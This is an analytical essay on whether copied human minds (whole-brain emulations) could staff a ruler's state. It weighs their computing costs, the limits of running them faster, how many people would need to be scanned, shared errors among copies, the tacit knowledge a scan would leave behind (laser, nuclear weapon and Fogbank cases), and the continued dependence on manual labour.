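Feng and colleagues' software saves memory partly by regenerating synapses from random numbers when it needs them, instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. Regeneration works because the model draws its individual synapses at random, within broad limits set by brain scans. It wouldn't work for an emulation of the engineer, which would have to store her actual synapses because her knowledge of the grid presumably depends on them.

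A more promising way to reduce computing is to update a synapse only when a signal reaches it. At seven signals a second, each synapse would need seven updates a second instead of the 10,000 that the simpler method makes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that such event-driven models could cut the computing for a whole brain by a few powers of ten, though the gain shrinks in dense, highly active networks. The cluster would still have to keep the state of every synapse in memory, so it could hold no more copies unless memory improved too.

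All these savings apply to a worker who could not learn anything new. The models behind the 2025 estimate omit long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that neuroscientists think underlie learning, so they could not form new memories. Feng and colleagues also left it out, because they thought there was too little biological evidence to model it across a whole brain. An emulation built this way might keep the skills the expert had when scanned, but it could not learn a ministry's procedures, and on a long task it might lose track of what it was doing, as some people with amnesia do. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the resources needed to add memory.

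Even if 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is enough, hardware could still take decades to become cheap. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, but memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold. Going from 10,000 chips per copy to one would take about 17 years at the growth rate of processing power and 39 at that of memory bandwidth.

Some much lower figures for the "computing power of the brain" concern task performance rather than copying a particular person. AI Impacts quotes a comparison of narrow AI tasks with narrow neural ones, which suggests that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, likewise investigated how much computing would match the brain's performance at tasks. A machine could match that performance without this engineer's memories or judgement, so the figures are relevant to AI agents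 but cannot be used to estimate the cost of a copy of her.

### What extra speed can and cannot do

If cost is proportional to speed, one copy running ten times faster than a person costs as much as ten copies at ordinary speed. Extra speed therefore doesn't increase the total hours of work that a given amount of hardware can do, but it helps with work that is hard to divide. For example, one person thinking ten times faster could write a coherent plan in a tenth of the time, which ten people working together could not do. Hanson therefore expects managers and programmers to run fast, with each fast manager supervising more people.

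Such speeds are a long way off. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a run of the Fudan University simulation in which 14,012 graphics chips took 65 seconds to compute one second of brain activity. At that rate, simulating a 40-hour working week would take more than 15 weeks.

Even with unlimited hardware, much of a job would still run at the speed of the outside world. If a fraction w of a project consists of waiting, and a copy thinks s times faster than a person, the project as a whole goes faster by a factor of

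1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

Suppose the engineer has a ten-week project to test a new kind of relay, and she spends two of those weeks waiting for the equipment to heat, cool and wear. At a thousand times human speed, her eight weeks of thinking would shrink to about an hour and twenty minutes, but the project would still take two weeks, making it only five times faster. Running her at a million times human speed would save little more than another hour. More copies could design more tests at once if the government had enough laboratories to run them. Hanson expects emulations to transform the economy, but he thinks their speed alone would add little to economic growth.

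Machines built for people would also seem very slow to her. A robot arm that takes five seconds to turn a valve would take well over an hour of her time. Hanson calculates that the natural body for an emulation at a thousand times human speed would be about a millimetre tall, too small to move a transformer. Such emulations would also have to be within 15 kilometres of one another to talk without noticeable delays, so a ruler would have to keep a very fast general staff in one area, where enemies or strikers could reach it.

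Dealing with unscanned people would hold the copies back in a similar way. A half-hour interview with a witness would last nearly three weeks for a copy running a thousand times faster. She could slow down or pause to save computing, but she could not make the witness talk faster. Copying would help a tax office more than speed would, because every caller could reach an inspector immediately. But an inspector who needed last year's receipts from a shopkeeper would still have to wait for the shopkeeper to find them.

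## How many different minds a society's skills require

On their first day, a million copies of fifty people know only what those fifty people know. A ruler who scanned only fifty grid engineers could keep the power on, but would have nobody to audit a bank or run a vaccine trial. The number of people a ruler needs to scan depends on how many kinds of work the state and its economy involve, and how many of those one person could learn.

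### Counting occupations

American federal agencies sort workers with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification*, which has 867 detailed occupations in 23 major groups. To cover them all, each of fifty templates would have to manage about seventeen. (Many of the 867 are manual, and would take robots as well as skill.)

O*NET, a US government database of job requirements built on the same classification, has a more detailed list. It contains 1,016 occupations and 56,495 job titles, though many of the titles are alternative names for the same job. Any such count depends heavily on how occupations are divided. The previous edition had 1,110 occupations, and the total fell because officials redrew the categories.

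Occupations could be divided much more finely. *The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) points out that the official list has a single entry for economists, although they specialise in labour, trade, finance and so on. Splitting every occupation that finely would produce tens of thousands of entries.

### How much one person can know

César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies, argues that there are so many specialities because most modern products take more know-how than one person can hold. He and his co-authors call the amount one person can hold a "personbyte". A product that needs 100 personbytes needs at least 100 people who know different things, either in one firm or spread across several. They note that an American undergraduate degree has taken four years for about four centuries, while knowledge has grown enormously. Universities responded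 by offering more subjects instead of lengthening the degree.

By this measure, a hundred copies started from one saved state hold one personbyte between them. They could do a hundred times as much of the template's work, but they could not make the product until they had learned different things. *Methods and Concepts in Economic Complexity* (2018) traces specialisation to three limits on how well people reason, how much they can learn, and how well they can pass on what they know. Copying avoids the third limit, at least within a clan (Hanson's word for all the copies descended from one original human), but it does not increase how much the grid engineer can hold in her head.

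Nobody has measured a personbyte. Researchers infer a country's know-how, usually from its exports. Chacua and Hartog (2026), in *Complexity*, explain that a country scores high if it exports many products that few other countries export. In 2024 Japan ranked first of 146 countries and Chad ranked last. The scores have predicted economic growth well, but Chacua and Hartog think the method needs firmer theoretical foundations, and there is no way to convert a score into a number of minds.

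A country also does not need every skill. The model in *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) predicts that the most capable economies will concentrate on complex products and make fewer kinds of things than the economies just below them. They import the rest. A ruler with copied workers could also specialize and import, but foreign suppliers can refuse to sell to him too.

### Hanson's thousand clans

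Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware by the time 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to emulated minds. He also expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. In a blog post, *The Future of Inequality*, he guessed a lower number, with most emulations coming from "a few hundred well-known clans". He expected a few clans to dominate each occupation, much as a few firms dominate the market for most products, and thought that probably no clan would exceed a third of the total.

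These are guesses about a competitive market with little regulation, and a ruler's minimum could be quite different. Suppose two clans can do tax law and one is 2% better at it. Employers will copy the better one, and the other will find little work. But a ruler who had scanned only the second clan's founder would still have a good tax office. Competition also keeps wages down, because a clan without rivals could demand more money. A ruler who owned both the computers and the saved states might not have to bargain at all. Such a ruler could therefore manage with far fewer than 1,000 templates if each could learn enough different jobs.

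### One template, many branches

Suppose the government has one template, the grid engineer, and wants her to cover all 867 occupations. It starts 867 copies from the same saved state and gives each a different course of training that lasts five years as the copy experiences them. If the copies run at ten times human speed, they finish in six months. The government then saves each copy's state and has 867 differently trained experts from one scan, any of whom it can copy thousands of times.

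The training adds up to 867 × 5 = 4,335 years of experience. A million copies working at ordinary speed accumulate that much in 38 hours. Even if each of the 56,495 job titles needed its own five-year course, the total would equal only about 103 days of that workforce's time. The hardware requirement is more substantial, though. At the 2025 estimate of 10,000 H100 chips per copy, running 867 trainees at ten times human speed would take about 87 million chips for six months. Running them at ordinary speed would take a tenth as many chips for five years.

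Branches can share their early stages. The 2010 edition of the official list had 16 engineering occupations. If they all began with the same two years of mathematics and physics, one copy could take those two years, and 16 copies of her could then spend three years each on a speciality. The total would be 50 years of training instead of 80. A planner could group jobs into branches by looking at which ones people already move between. Chacua and Hartog cite work by Frank Neffke and Martin Henning that uses workers' moves between industries to map which industries need similar skills.

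Branching also avoids the limit that career length puts on learning many occupations. Learning seventeen occupations one after another, at five years each, would take a person 85 years. If the engineer was 45 when she was scanned, all seventeen of her branches would finish training at a subjective age of 50.

Hidalgo's limit therefore applies to each branch. If a product needs 100 personbytes, a government needs at least 100 differently trained copies to make it, but they could all come from one scan if the scanned person could learn any of the 100 parts. The number of people a government must scan depends heavily on how many different skills one person's copies can learn.

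### What limits branching

One difficulty is finding teachers. Books would help, but for many jobs a trainee would have to slow down to ordinary human speed and learn from people who already do them. Some know-how is held by teams or tied to particular places, so no single person could teach it. The electricians, judges and quartermasters needed as teachers could also refuse, so a ruler might need broad cooperation once more while building the workforce meant to replace it.

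People also differ in what they can learn to do well. General intelligence helps in most jobs, but it explains only a small part of the difference in performance. A 2022 review of hiring research by Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.31 between tests of general ability and job performance, which means that test scores account for about a tenth of the variation between workers. The rest comes from things like temperament, experience and motivation, as well as from errors in measuring performance. An engineer who is happiest alone with a fault diagram might still be a poor negotiator after fifteen years of training. Testing thousands of teaching methods on copies of her, as Shulman suggests, would find the best way to teach her, but every copy would start with the same aptitudes and temperament.

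A government would then want at least one person suited to each broad type of work. If one or two templates were enough for each of the 23 major groups, it would need 23 to 46 templates. This is a rough guess and probably too low, since surgeons and pharmacists belong to the same group. Still, it suggests that fifty well-chosen templates might cover most of a state's office work. There is no direct evidence, because nobody has ever retrained one adult in seventeen different ways.

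Choosing a template's age involves a trade-off between adaptability and skill. Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine found in 2015, using tests taken by tens of thousands of people, that mental speed peaks around the end of secondary school while vocabulary keeps improving past fifty. Sotala and Valpola (2012) note in *Coalescing Minds* that areas of the cortex lose much of their ability to take on new functions as the brain matures. A 20-year-old template would probably branch widely but start with little skill, while a 55-year-old would bring decades of skill but might retrain poorly outside her own field. Hanson expects emulations to work mostly at subjective ages of 50 or more and to become too inflexible to compete only after a few subjective centuries, though no human brain has lasted long enough to test the second claim.

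There is also no known way to merge branches into one mind that keeps what each has learned. Suppose one copy of the engineer has spent five years on grid control and another has spent five years on contract law. If the government now wants somebody who knows both, it can train a third copy in both subjects, which takes ten years, or it can have the two specialists talk to each other.

Hanson raised this problem in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman's paper. He objected that when short-lived copies of one central emulation adapt to different tasks, there may be "no easy way to merge their minds", so the central emulation would not gain from most of what they learned. The version that did best on average might also be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson accepted that one intensely trained emulation could supply all the workers for some range of tasks. But a ruler would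 still have many separately trained versions to keep up to date and loyal.

Merging is difficult because different kinds of learning probably change many of the same synapses. If legal training strengthened one connection by three units and grid training weakened it by two, adding the changes would strengthen it by one, which matches neither original change. The merged mind might be worse at both jobs. An operator could list every synapse that differed between the two saved states, but nobody would know which differences stored the knowledge of contract law.

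Sotala and Valpola are more hopeful. They suggest connecting minds through an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that would gradually learn to exchange information with it, and think this could pool the changes each mind had made. They call their proposal speculative and admit that it leaves out many practical details. The bundle of fibres joining the two halves of a human brain has 200 to 250 million axons, whereas a brain implant they cite had 96 electrodes. Emulations would not need electrodes, and two branches of the same template would start with identical wiring, which might make connecting them easier, but they would still have to learn to interpret each other's signals.

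### Shared mistakes

Even if a single template could learn everything, a ruler would have reason to scan more people, because copies from the same saved state share the original's blind spots. If an engineer tends to trust reassuring instrument readings, a copy checking another copy's work is likely to trust them too.

The cost is easiest to see in a vote. Take eleven advisers who answer yes-or-no questions, each of whom is wrong 20% of the time, and let the majority decide. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least six of them are wrong at once. The probability of that is

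Σ C(11, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 11,

which comes to about 1.2%.

Now suppose that all eleven advisers are right or wrong together on a fraction c of questions and err independently on the rest. Each adviser is still wrong 20% of the time, and c is the correlation between any two advisers' errors. The majority is then wrong with probability 0.2c + 0.012(1 − c).

| Correlation between advisers' errors (c) | Majority error, 11 advisers | Majority error, unlimited advisers |
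|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 4.9% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 10.6% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 18.1% | 18% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.5, replacing eleven copies with a million would cut the error rate only from 10.6% to 10%. Adding different people lowers it much more. If each template's copies always agree with one another and the templates err independently, the error rate of a majority vote is 10.4% with three templates, 5.8% with five, and 1.2% with eleven. Copies of the same eleven templates could sit on every panel in the government, since each template could have a branch trained in every subject.

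Nobody knows what the correlation between copies would be, but psychologists have tried something similar by asking one person the same question twice. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people to estimate facts such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States. They then asked for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging a person's two guesses reduced the error. With an immediate second guess, the gain was about a tenth of what a second person's guess would have given, and after three weeks it was about a third. Copies that had worked apart for a few weeks might therefore make somewhat better advisers than fresh ones. Replacing them all from one saved state, as Shulman proposes to keep them loyal, would lose that benefit.

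Using different people does not guarantee independent errors either. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Most of the programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the cases, far more often than if their errors had been independent, and on two cases eight failed at once. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different people got them wrong. Eleven templates who had all attended the same staff college would probably do worse than the 1.2% in the calculation.

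Sameness does make errors easier to correct. If every copy of the engineer underestimates the cost of repairs by 15%, her employer can raise every estimate by the same proportion. That is much simpler than finding out how each of 20,000 different engineers tends to go wrong. But somebody other than her copies will probably have to notice the error first.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Voting is a simple kind of cooperation, and most teams do something closer to searching for a solution. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a well-known model of such a search. Their problem solvers look for the highest number on a ring of 2,000 random values. Each solver can jump ahead by only three fixed distances, and stops when none of its jumps leads to a higher value. The next solver then continues from the same place. Ten solvers chosen at random reached an average value of about 94.5, while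 the ten who did best alone reached 92.6. The best solvers tended to use similar jumps and so to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked as trivial in 2014. The theorem assumes that wherever one solver is stuck, some other solver can make progress. It also draws from such a large pool that the group of "best" solvers consists of copies of the single best one. The varied group then does better because the copies all get stuck at the same point, and someone in the varied group can always go further. This is a serious objection to using the theorem as hiring advice, since no employer has ever had to choose between a mixed team and ten identical people. A ruler with one template, however, would have exactly the team of copies that Thompson thought made the comparison unfair.

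Other critics question the use of random numbers. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues showed in 2019 that groups of the best solvers can do better than random groups if neighbouring values on the ring are related, so that a method that works in one place tends to work in others. Grid engineering presumably resembles this case more than the random one. A ruler would want copies of his best engineer for routine faults, and a varied team would be most useful for faults she had already failed to fix.

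Studies of real teams find smaller effects than one might expect from the model. In 2007, Sujin and Irwin Horwitz combined the results of earlier studies and found that teams with varied expertise and experience did slightly better work, while variety in age, sex or ethnicity made no clear difference. Similarly, Hanson expects emulated teams to be alike in features such as age but to draw on varied sources of information and styles of thinking.

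### The growing burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones has argued that each generation has to learn more before it can add anything new. He tested this in "The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man" (2009), using American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Inventors' age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, teams were growing by about 17% per decade, and inventors were becoming more specialised. In a separate study of Nobel prizewinners and great inventors, he found that those at the end of the century began producing major ideas about eight years later in life than those at the beginning.

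The longer training would take up little of a copied workforce's time. Even if each of the 867 branches took fifteen years instead of five, a million copies could get through the total of about 13,000 years of experience in less than five days. But the extra years would not necessarily make each copy broader, because there is more to learn in every field. Research would still need larger teams of narrower specialists, and since branches cannot merge, those specialists would have to explain things to one another as people do now.

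Experts explaining things to each other works badly when none of them knows what needs explaining. Sotala and Valpola give the example of a connection between economics and physics that only somebody with deep knowledge of both fields could notice. An economist wouldn't know to ask a physicist about it, and the physicist would have no reason to bring it up. A government could train some copies in two fields, but 867 occupations make 375,411 possible pairs, and it would have to guess which ones were worth training.

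A ruler could probably keep existing power stations and tax offices running with a few dozen templates. Developing new medicines and weapons would be harder, especially in competition with rival states that still had millions of different people working on them. He could keep some universities open with unscanned researchers, but then he would need their cooperation.

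## Tacit knowledge: what a scan would capture and what it would leave behind

A government could scan someone from every occupation it needs and still find that the copies could not do the work. A faithful scan of an expert's brain would capture the knowledge in her head, but her usefulness also depends on her colleagues, equipment, suppliers and workplace, which the scan would leave behind.

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that its holder cannot fully write down. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright: for a given lean, the curvature of the turn must vary inversely with the square of the speed.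 Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help anyone ride.

Until now, people have acquired such knowledge mainly by practice and from one another. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, on which tacit knowledge cannot effectively be stored or transferred by wholly impersonal means. Emulation would be an exception. An operator could store a cyclist's skill in a file and copy it, though nobody had ever stated the rule. Dwarkesh, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, makes this point about future AI workers, whom a company could copy "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". (He calls the essay speculation and gives it a 25% chance of being roughly right.)

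Polanyi also described watching a machine for blowing light bulbs, newly imported into Hungary, fail for a whole year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany. This case is harder to classify, because a copied German operator would have solved the problem if the Hungarians lacked a knack that the Germans had, but might have failed too if the difference lay in the glass or the gas supply.

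### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), distinguishes relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. Relational knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has done so, because people keep it secret, assume everyone knows it or don't realise it matters. Somatic knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on how human bodies and brains work. Collective knowledge belongs to a society and changes with it. For example, to cycle through a city, you need to know what its drivers expect of cyclists, which differs from place to place. In a review of the book, Taber (2013) explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society and regards individuals as parasites on it.

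A scan should capture somatic knowledge, though a copy would need a suitable body, simulated or robotic, to use it. It should also capture the template's relational knowledge, including useful habits whose importance she has never noticed, but it would miss anything her colleagues had kept from her or never thought to mention. The copy would bring only the template's own share of collective knowledge, as it stood on the day of the scan. She could keep it up to date by continuing to live among people, but not if she lasted only an hour.

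### The laser that nobody built from instructions

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser. It was fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how seven British laboratories learned to make one. He found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone, despite a considerable literature by then. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and staff exchanges with others that already had a working laser. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who had "all the particulars" but had never built one.

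Rivalry was part of the problem. Scientists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing, so visitors missed whatever they didn't know to ask about. But even the builders often didn't know what mattered. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (its resistance to rapid changes in current) stopped the laser from working. People who had visited another laboratory built a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode. One laboratory also struggled to machine its electrodes to an exact mathematical curve, which proved unnecessary. Another filed them roughly to shape and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

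A copied laser builder would have put the capacitor in the right place out of habit, whether or not he knew why. Copies of him could have worked in all seven laboratories at once, with no reason to keep secrets from one another. They would not have fully understood the device, because nobody did. One British group built what looked like an exact replica of a working laser, could not make it work and gave up. Copies of an experienced builder might have found the fault, since only experience enabled one of the Canadians to see that another laboratory's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people had thought insignificant.

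Copying an experimenter could sometimes save a great deal of time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how slowly a vibrating piece loses energy. Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat the measurements, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

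### Nuclear weapons and the people who design them

Building a nuclear weapon requires an industry, unlike building a laser, which can be done in one room. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". A later government would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it.

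A study reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with American weapons designers. They said that a newcomer with a suitable background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but found the subject "too dynamic". By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. By scanning all fifty, a government could keep their expertise after they retired.

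A workforce of copied weapons designers would still lack the people who turned the designs into objects. Workers in the production plants learned to bridge gaps in the specifications. For one bonding process, engineers had tried several instruments and found none as good as the human eye at recognising a clean metal surface. The designers also depended on the plants for information. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory were dealing with 150 to 200 reports a month for each weapon system about parts with nicks or scratches that might or might not matter.

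Britain's first atomic bomb project comes closest to testing what experts can carry away in their heads. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the wartime American laboratory, across many of its divisions. From 1947 they tried to duplicate the American bomb, using a manual they had partly compiled from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they had not been involved in every part of the work. None of them, for instance, knew how to make crucibles that molten plutonium would not corrode. The project took five years, longer than the original, and by 1952 more than 1,000 staff were working on the weapon alone.

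Making hundreds of copies of its twenty veterans would have helped the project with staffing, because other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled people. But the copies would have known no more about crucibles than the veterans did. Britain would also have needed to scan an American metallurgist, and to know beforehand that his knowledge was important. A ruler choosing whom to copy would have the same difficulty, because nobody has a complete list of who knows what.

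There are reasons to discount some of this evidence. MacKenzie acknowledges that the designers may have stressed their own judgement to argue against a ban on nuclear testing, though he adds that colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny its importance. Most of the designers also worked on sophisticated weapons, which are less forgiving than simple ones. The Soviet team had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs but nobody who had worked at Los Alamos, and it took four years to build a bomb, less time than the British. That seems to count against the value of personal experience, but Stalin gave the Soviet project enormous priority. Both countries also had to produce the nuclear material as well as design the bomb, so MacKenzie draws no conclusion about how long design alone takes.

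### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a warhead that the United States Navy carries on its Trident missiles. American plants made it in the 1980s and then stopped. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, decided to refurbish them and needed more Fogbank. The Herald reports that the old production plant had been torn down in the 1990s. It quotes a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which found that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* says the agency briefly considered a substitute. The GAO reported that the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, to September 2008, and that the agency spent $69 million on Fogbank's production problems.

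Sources disagree about how much of this was due to lost knowledge. The NNSA called the problems normal for a new production line but admitted that retirements had made them worse, in answers reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Center reads the auditors' report as evidence of bad management. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* likewise argues that the agency needed only to give the work some emphasis, and notes that others had cited the loss of skilled workers as a reason to build new warheads. So each side had an interest in how people explained the delay.

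Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* published the technical cause in a 2009 article. One of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the finished material depended on, though the original workers never knew this. The new plant cleaned that ingredient more thoroughly and removed the impurity.

Copies of an experienced Fogbank worker would have remembered the steps that nobody had recorded and would probably have recognised a bad batch sooner, which might have saved months. But they would still have made more bad batches, even while following the old procedure correctly, because the new ingredient was purer. Nobody in the 1980s knew that the process depended on an impurity, so no scan could have captured that fact.

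### When a star scientist dies

Fogbank's makers and their plant disappeared together, so it is hard to say how much each loss mattered. A scientist's death allows a cleaner comparison because the laboratories and colleagues remain.

In "Superstar Extinction" (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. After a death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The loss was tied more to having worked on similar problems than to having worked in the same place, so the collaborators probably missed the scientist's ideas more than any practical help. A copy of the scientist could have kept supplying ideas, and to far more people than the original had time for.

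A ruler, though, would more often have the star without the collaborators. Wall Street's star analysts are in a similar position when they change employers. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda found that their performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The drop was largest for those who moved alone or joined weaker firms. Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano found in 2006 that heart surgeons who operated at several hospitals got better results at a hospital as they did more operations there, but not as they did more elsewhere. The surgeon's brain was the same in each hospital, so some of the skill must have depended on familiar staff and equipment. Copying the whole team, including the nurses, would preserve part of that skill.

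Keeping a star forever also has a drawback. In a 2019 study of the deaths of 452 star scientists, Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that collaborators published less in the star's field afterwards but outsiders published about 8% more, and that these extra papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a living leader. If ten thousand copies of one admired physicist ran a country's weapons research, newcomers might never get their chance.

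### Knowledge that changes every day

An economy depends on a great deal of knowledge besides expertise. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek drew attention to knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a machine is standing idle or that a ship is about to sail half empty. No single person has all this knowledge, and much of it is out of date by the following week. Statistics cannot convey it to a central planner because they lump together things that differ in location and quality.

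Hayek concluded that people on the spot should make most decisions, and should learn from prices what they need to know about conditions elsewhere. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without having to find out whether a mine has closed or somebody has invented a new use for it.

Suppose a ruler copies an excellent official from the food ministry and puts a copy in charge of each district. Every copy knows how to organise a harvest, but not that a bridge near one village has been closed since Tuesday, or that the miller there has some diesel to spare. In the official's old district, a dozen people would ring her about such things. Every copy remembers their telephone numbers, but these people may be less helpful if copies have taken their friends' jobs.

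The best reply is that the copies could collect the information themselves. A government with a million copies could assign one to every village, which no human ministry can do, and give her access to the village's cameras, payment records and satellite pictures. She could also make decisions there, as Hayek recommended. Dwarkesh goes further and imagines a central AI that absorbs everything its copies have seen. Emulations have no known way to merge their memories, so they would have to send one another reports, which always leave things out. Dwarkesh still expects AI-run firms to need profit and loss as an outside check on their plans.

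Observation works less well on people who do not want to help. In 1958 China's government announced a grain harvest of about 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was probably near 200 million. Local officials had inflated their returns under pressure from above, the state took grain based on those returns, and the result was one of the worst famines in history. Copied officials might have reported honestly if the ruler wanted them to, but they would still have depended on what farmers and factory managers told them. In the 1950s Joseph Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers and found that they had routinely understated what their factories could produce, to keep the next year's target low.

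Satellites can measure a wheat field, but they can't detect a worn bearing that a mechanic has noticed and decided not to mention. An inspector would have to know to ask about it, much as visitors to Collins's laboratories would have had to know what to ask about the lasers. Prices give people a reason to reveal what they know, since a miller who wants to sell his diesel has to tell somebody he has it. A ruler could keep markets for that purpose, but he would still need the traders to go on trading, even if he didn't need their loyalty.

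### How a scan ages

A saved state has an advantage over any human institution because it does not lose knowledge. Copies of a Fogbank worker scanned in 1985 would still have known the process in 2005. The United States held its last full nuclear test in 1992, and Gusterson (2005) describes the laboratories training a new generation to maintain devices they cannot test. A copy of a designer scanned before 1992 could tell these trainees what real tests were like.

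A copied expert's knowledge would go out of date as the world changed after the scan. MacKenzie's sources point out that suppliers close, safety rules prohibit old materials, no two batches are quite the same, and the weapons themselves decay. Nobody knows how fast an expert's knowledge typically goes out of date. If a tenth of what a job requires changed each year, only about 35% of it would be unchanged after ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At 3% a year, about 74% would be unchanged.

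Copies may not notice that they are out of date. The United States stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958, and some designers came to trust their calculations more as the senior staff left. A later test showed that these designers had severely underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. Copies of one designer could become overconfident in the same way if they worked only with simulations and one another.

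The copies could update their knowledge by reading whatever practitioners have written down. To learn what isn't written down, they would need human teachers, as they did for their first training, and a ruler who had dismissed his engineers might have to ask them back. Even engineers who agreed could leave out something important, and the copies would have no easy way to tell. The copies could instead learn by trial and error, as the Soviet bomb team did when it repeated much of the American work despite having Fuchs's description. That takes more time and material but requires less cooperation from other people.

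Since one retrained copy can supply what it has learned to all the rest, a ruler would depend on teachers most at first, and less as copies took over more of the work and became the practitioners. The dependence would last longest in work that people still did. If human crews repair the power lines, they will be the first to learn how a new type of insulator fails, and the copies in the control room will know only what the crews choose to tell them.

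## Dependence on robots and human manual labour

Copies of the grid engineer could diagnose a failed transformer within seconds of the alarm, but they could not replace it. A transformer in a large substation can weigh more than 200 tonnes. People wind its copper coils, haul it to the site on a special trailer, lift it into place and connect it. A ruler who had replaced all his officials and engineers with copies would still need people or robots to do this kind of work, and the copies would depend on it too because they stop when the power fails.

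### Work that still needs hands

A large data centre can take several thousand people to build and a few hundred to run, since technicians have to replace failed chips, power supplies and cooling pumps. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimates in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that an AI chip lasts four to six years, so a ruler who lost his supply of new chips would lose most of his copies within about six years. Chip factories are highly automated, but people still service the machines, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. Power lines need repair crews and copper from mines. The ruler also needs farms, lorries and shops to feed all these workers.

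Police and armies already use remote-controlled machines to apply force. In 2016, police in Dallas drove a bomb-disposal robot up to a gunman and killed him with explosives. In Ukraine, both armies do much of their killing with drones but still hold ground with infantry. A ruler needs people, or robots with usable hands, on the spot to arrest somebody, search a house or keep order in a food queue.

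Physical work takes up roughly a third of American working hours, according to a finding by the consulting firm McKinsey reported in Robotics & Automation News (2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which sorts jobs by the strength they require, classed 30.3% of jobs as sedentary, 33.7% as light, 29.1% as medium and 6.2% as heavy in 2025. Light jobs may still require manual work. The bureau rates almost 89% of laundry and dry-cleaning jobs as light, but software cannot load a washing machine. The physical share is higher in poorer countries. About a quarter of the world's workers are in farming, compared with under 2% in the United States.

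McKinsey also estimated how much work existing technology could take over if companies redesigned their operations around it. NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* reports the estimate as 44% of working hours for software and 13% for robots. Since McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* defines a robot as any machine that automates physical work, the 13% amounts to about two-fifths of all physical work. The estimate is of technical potential, which very few employers have come close to reaching.

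### Robots steered by emulations

An emulated electrician would bring decades of manual practice. She knows how hard she can turn a screw before the thread strips, and she can feel when a cable has caught on something behind a wall. A good scan should capture most of this physical skill. But the spinal cord handles some reflexes and helps coordinate movement, so engineers would have to replace it with a model if the scan stopped at the skull.

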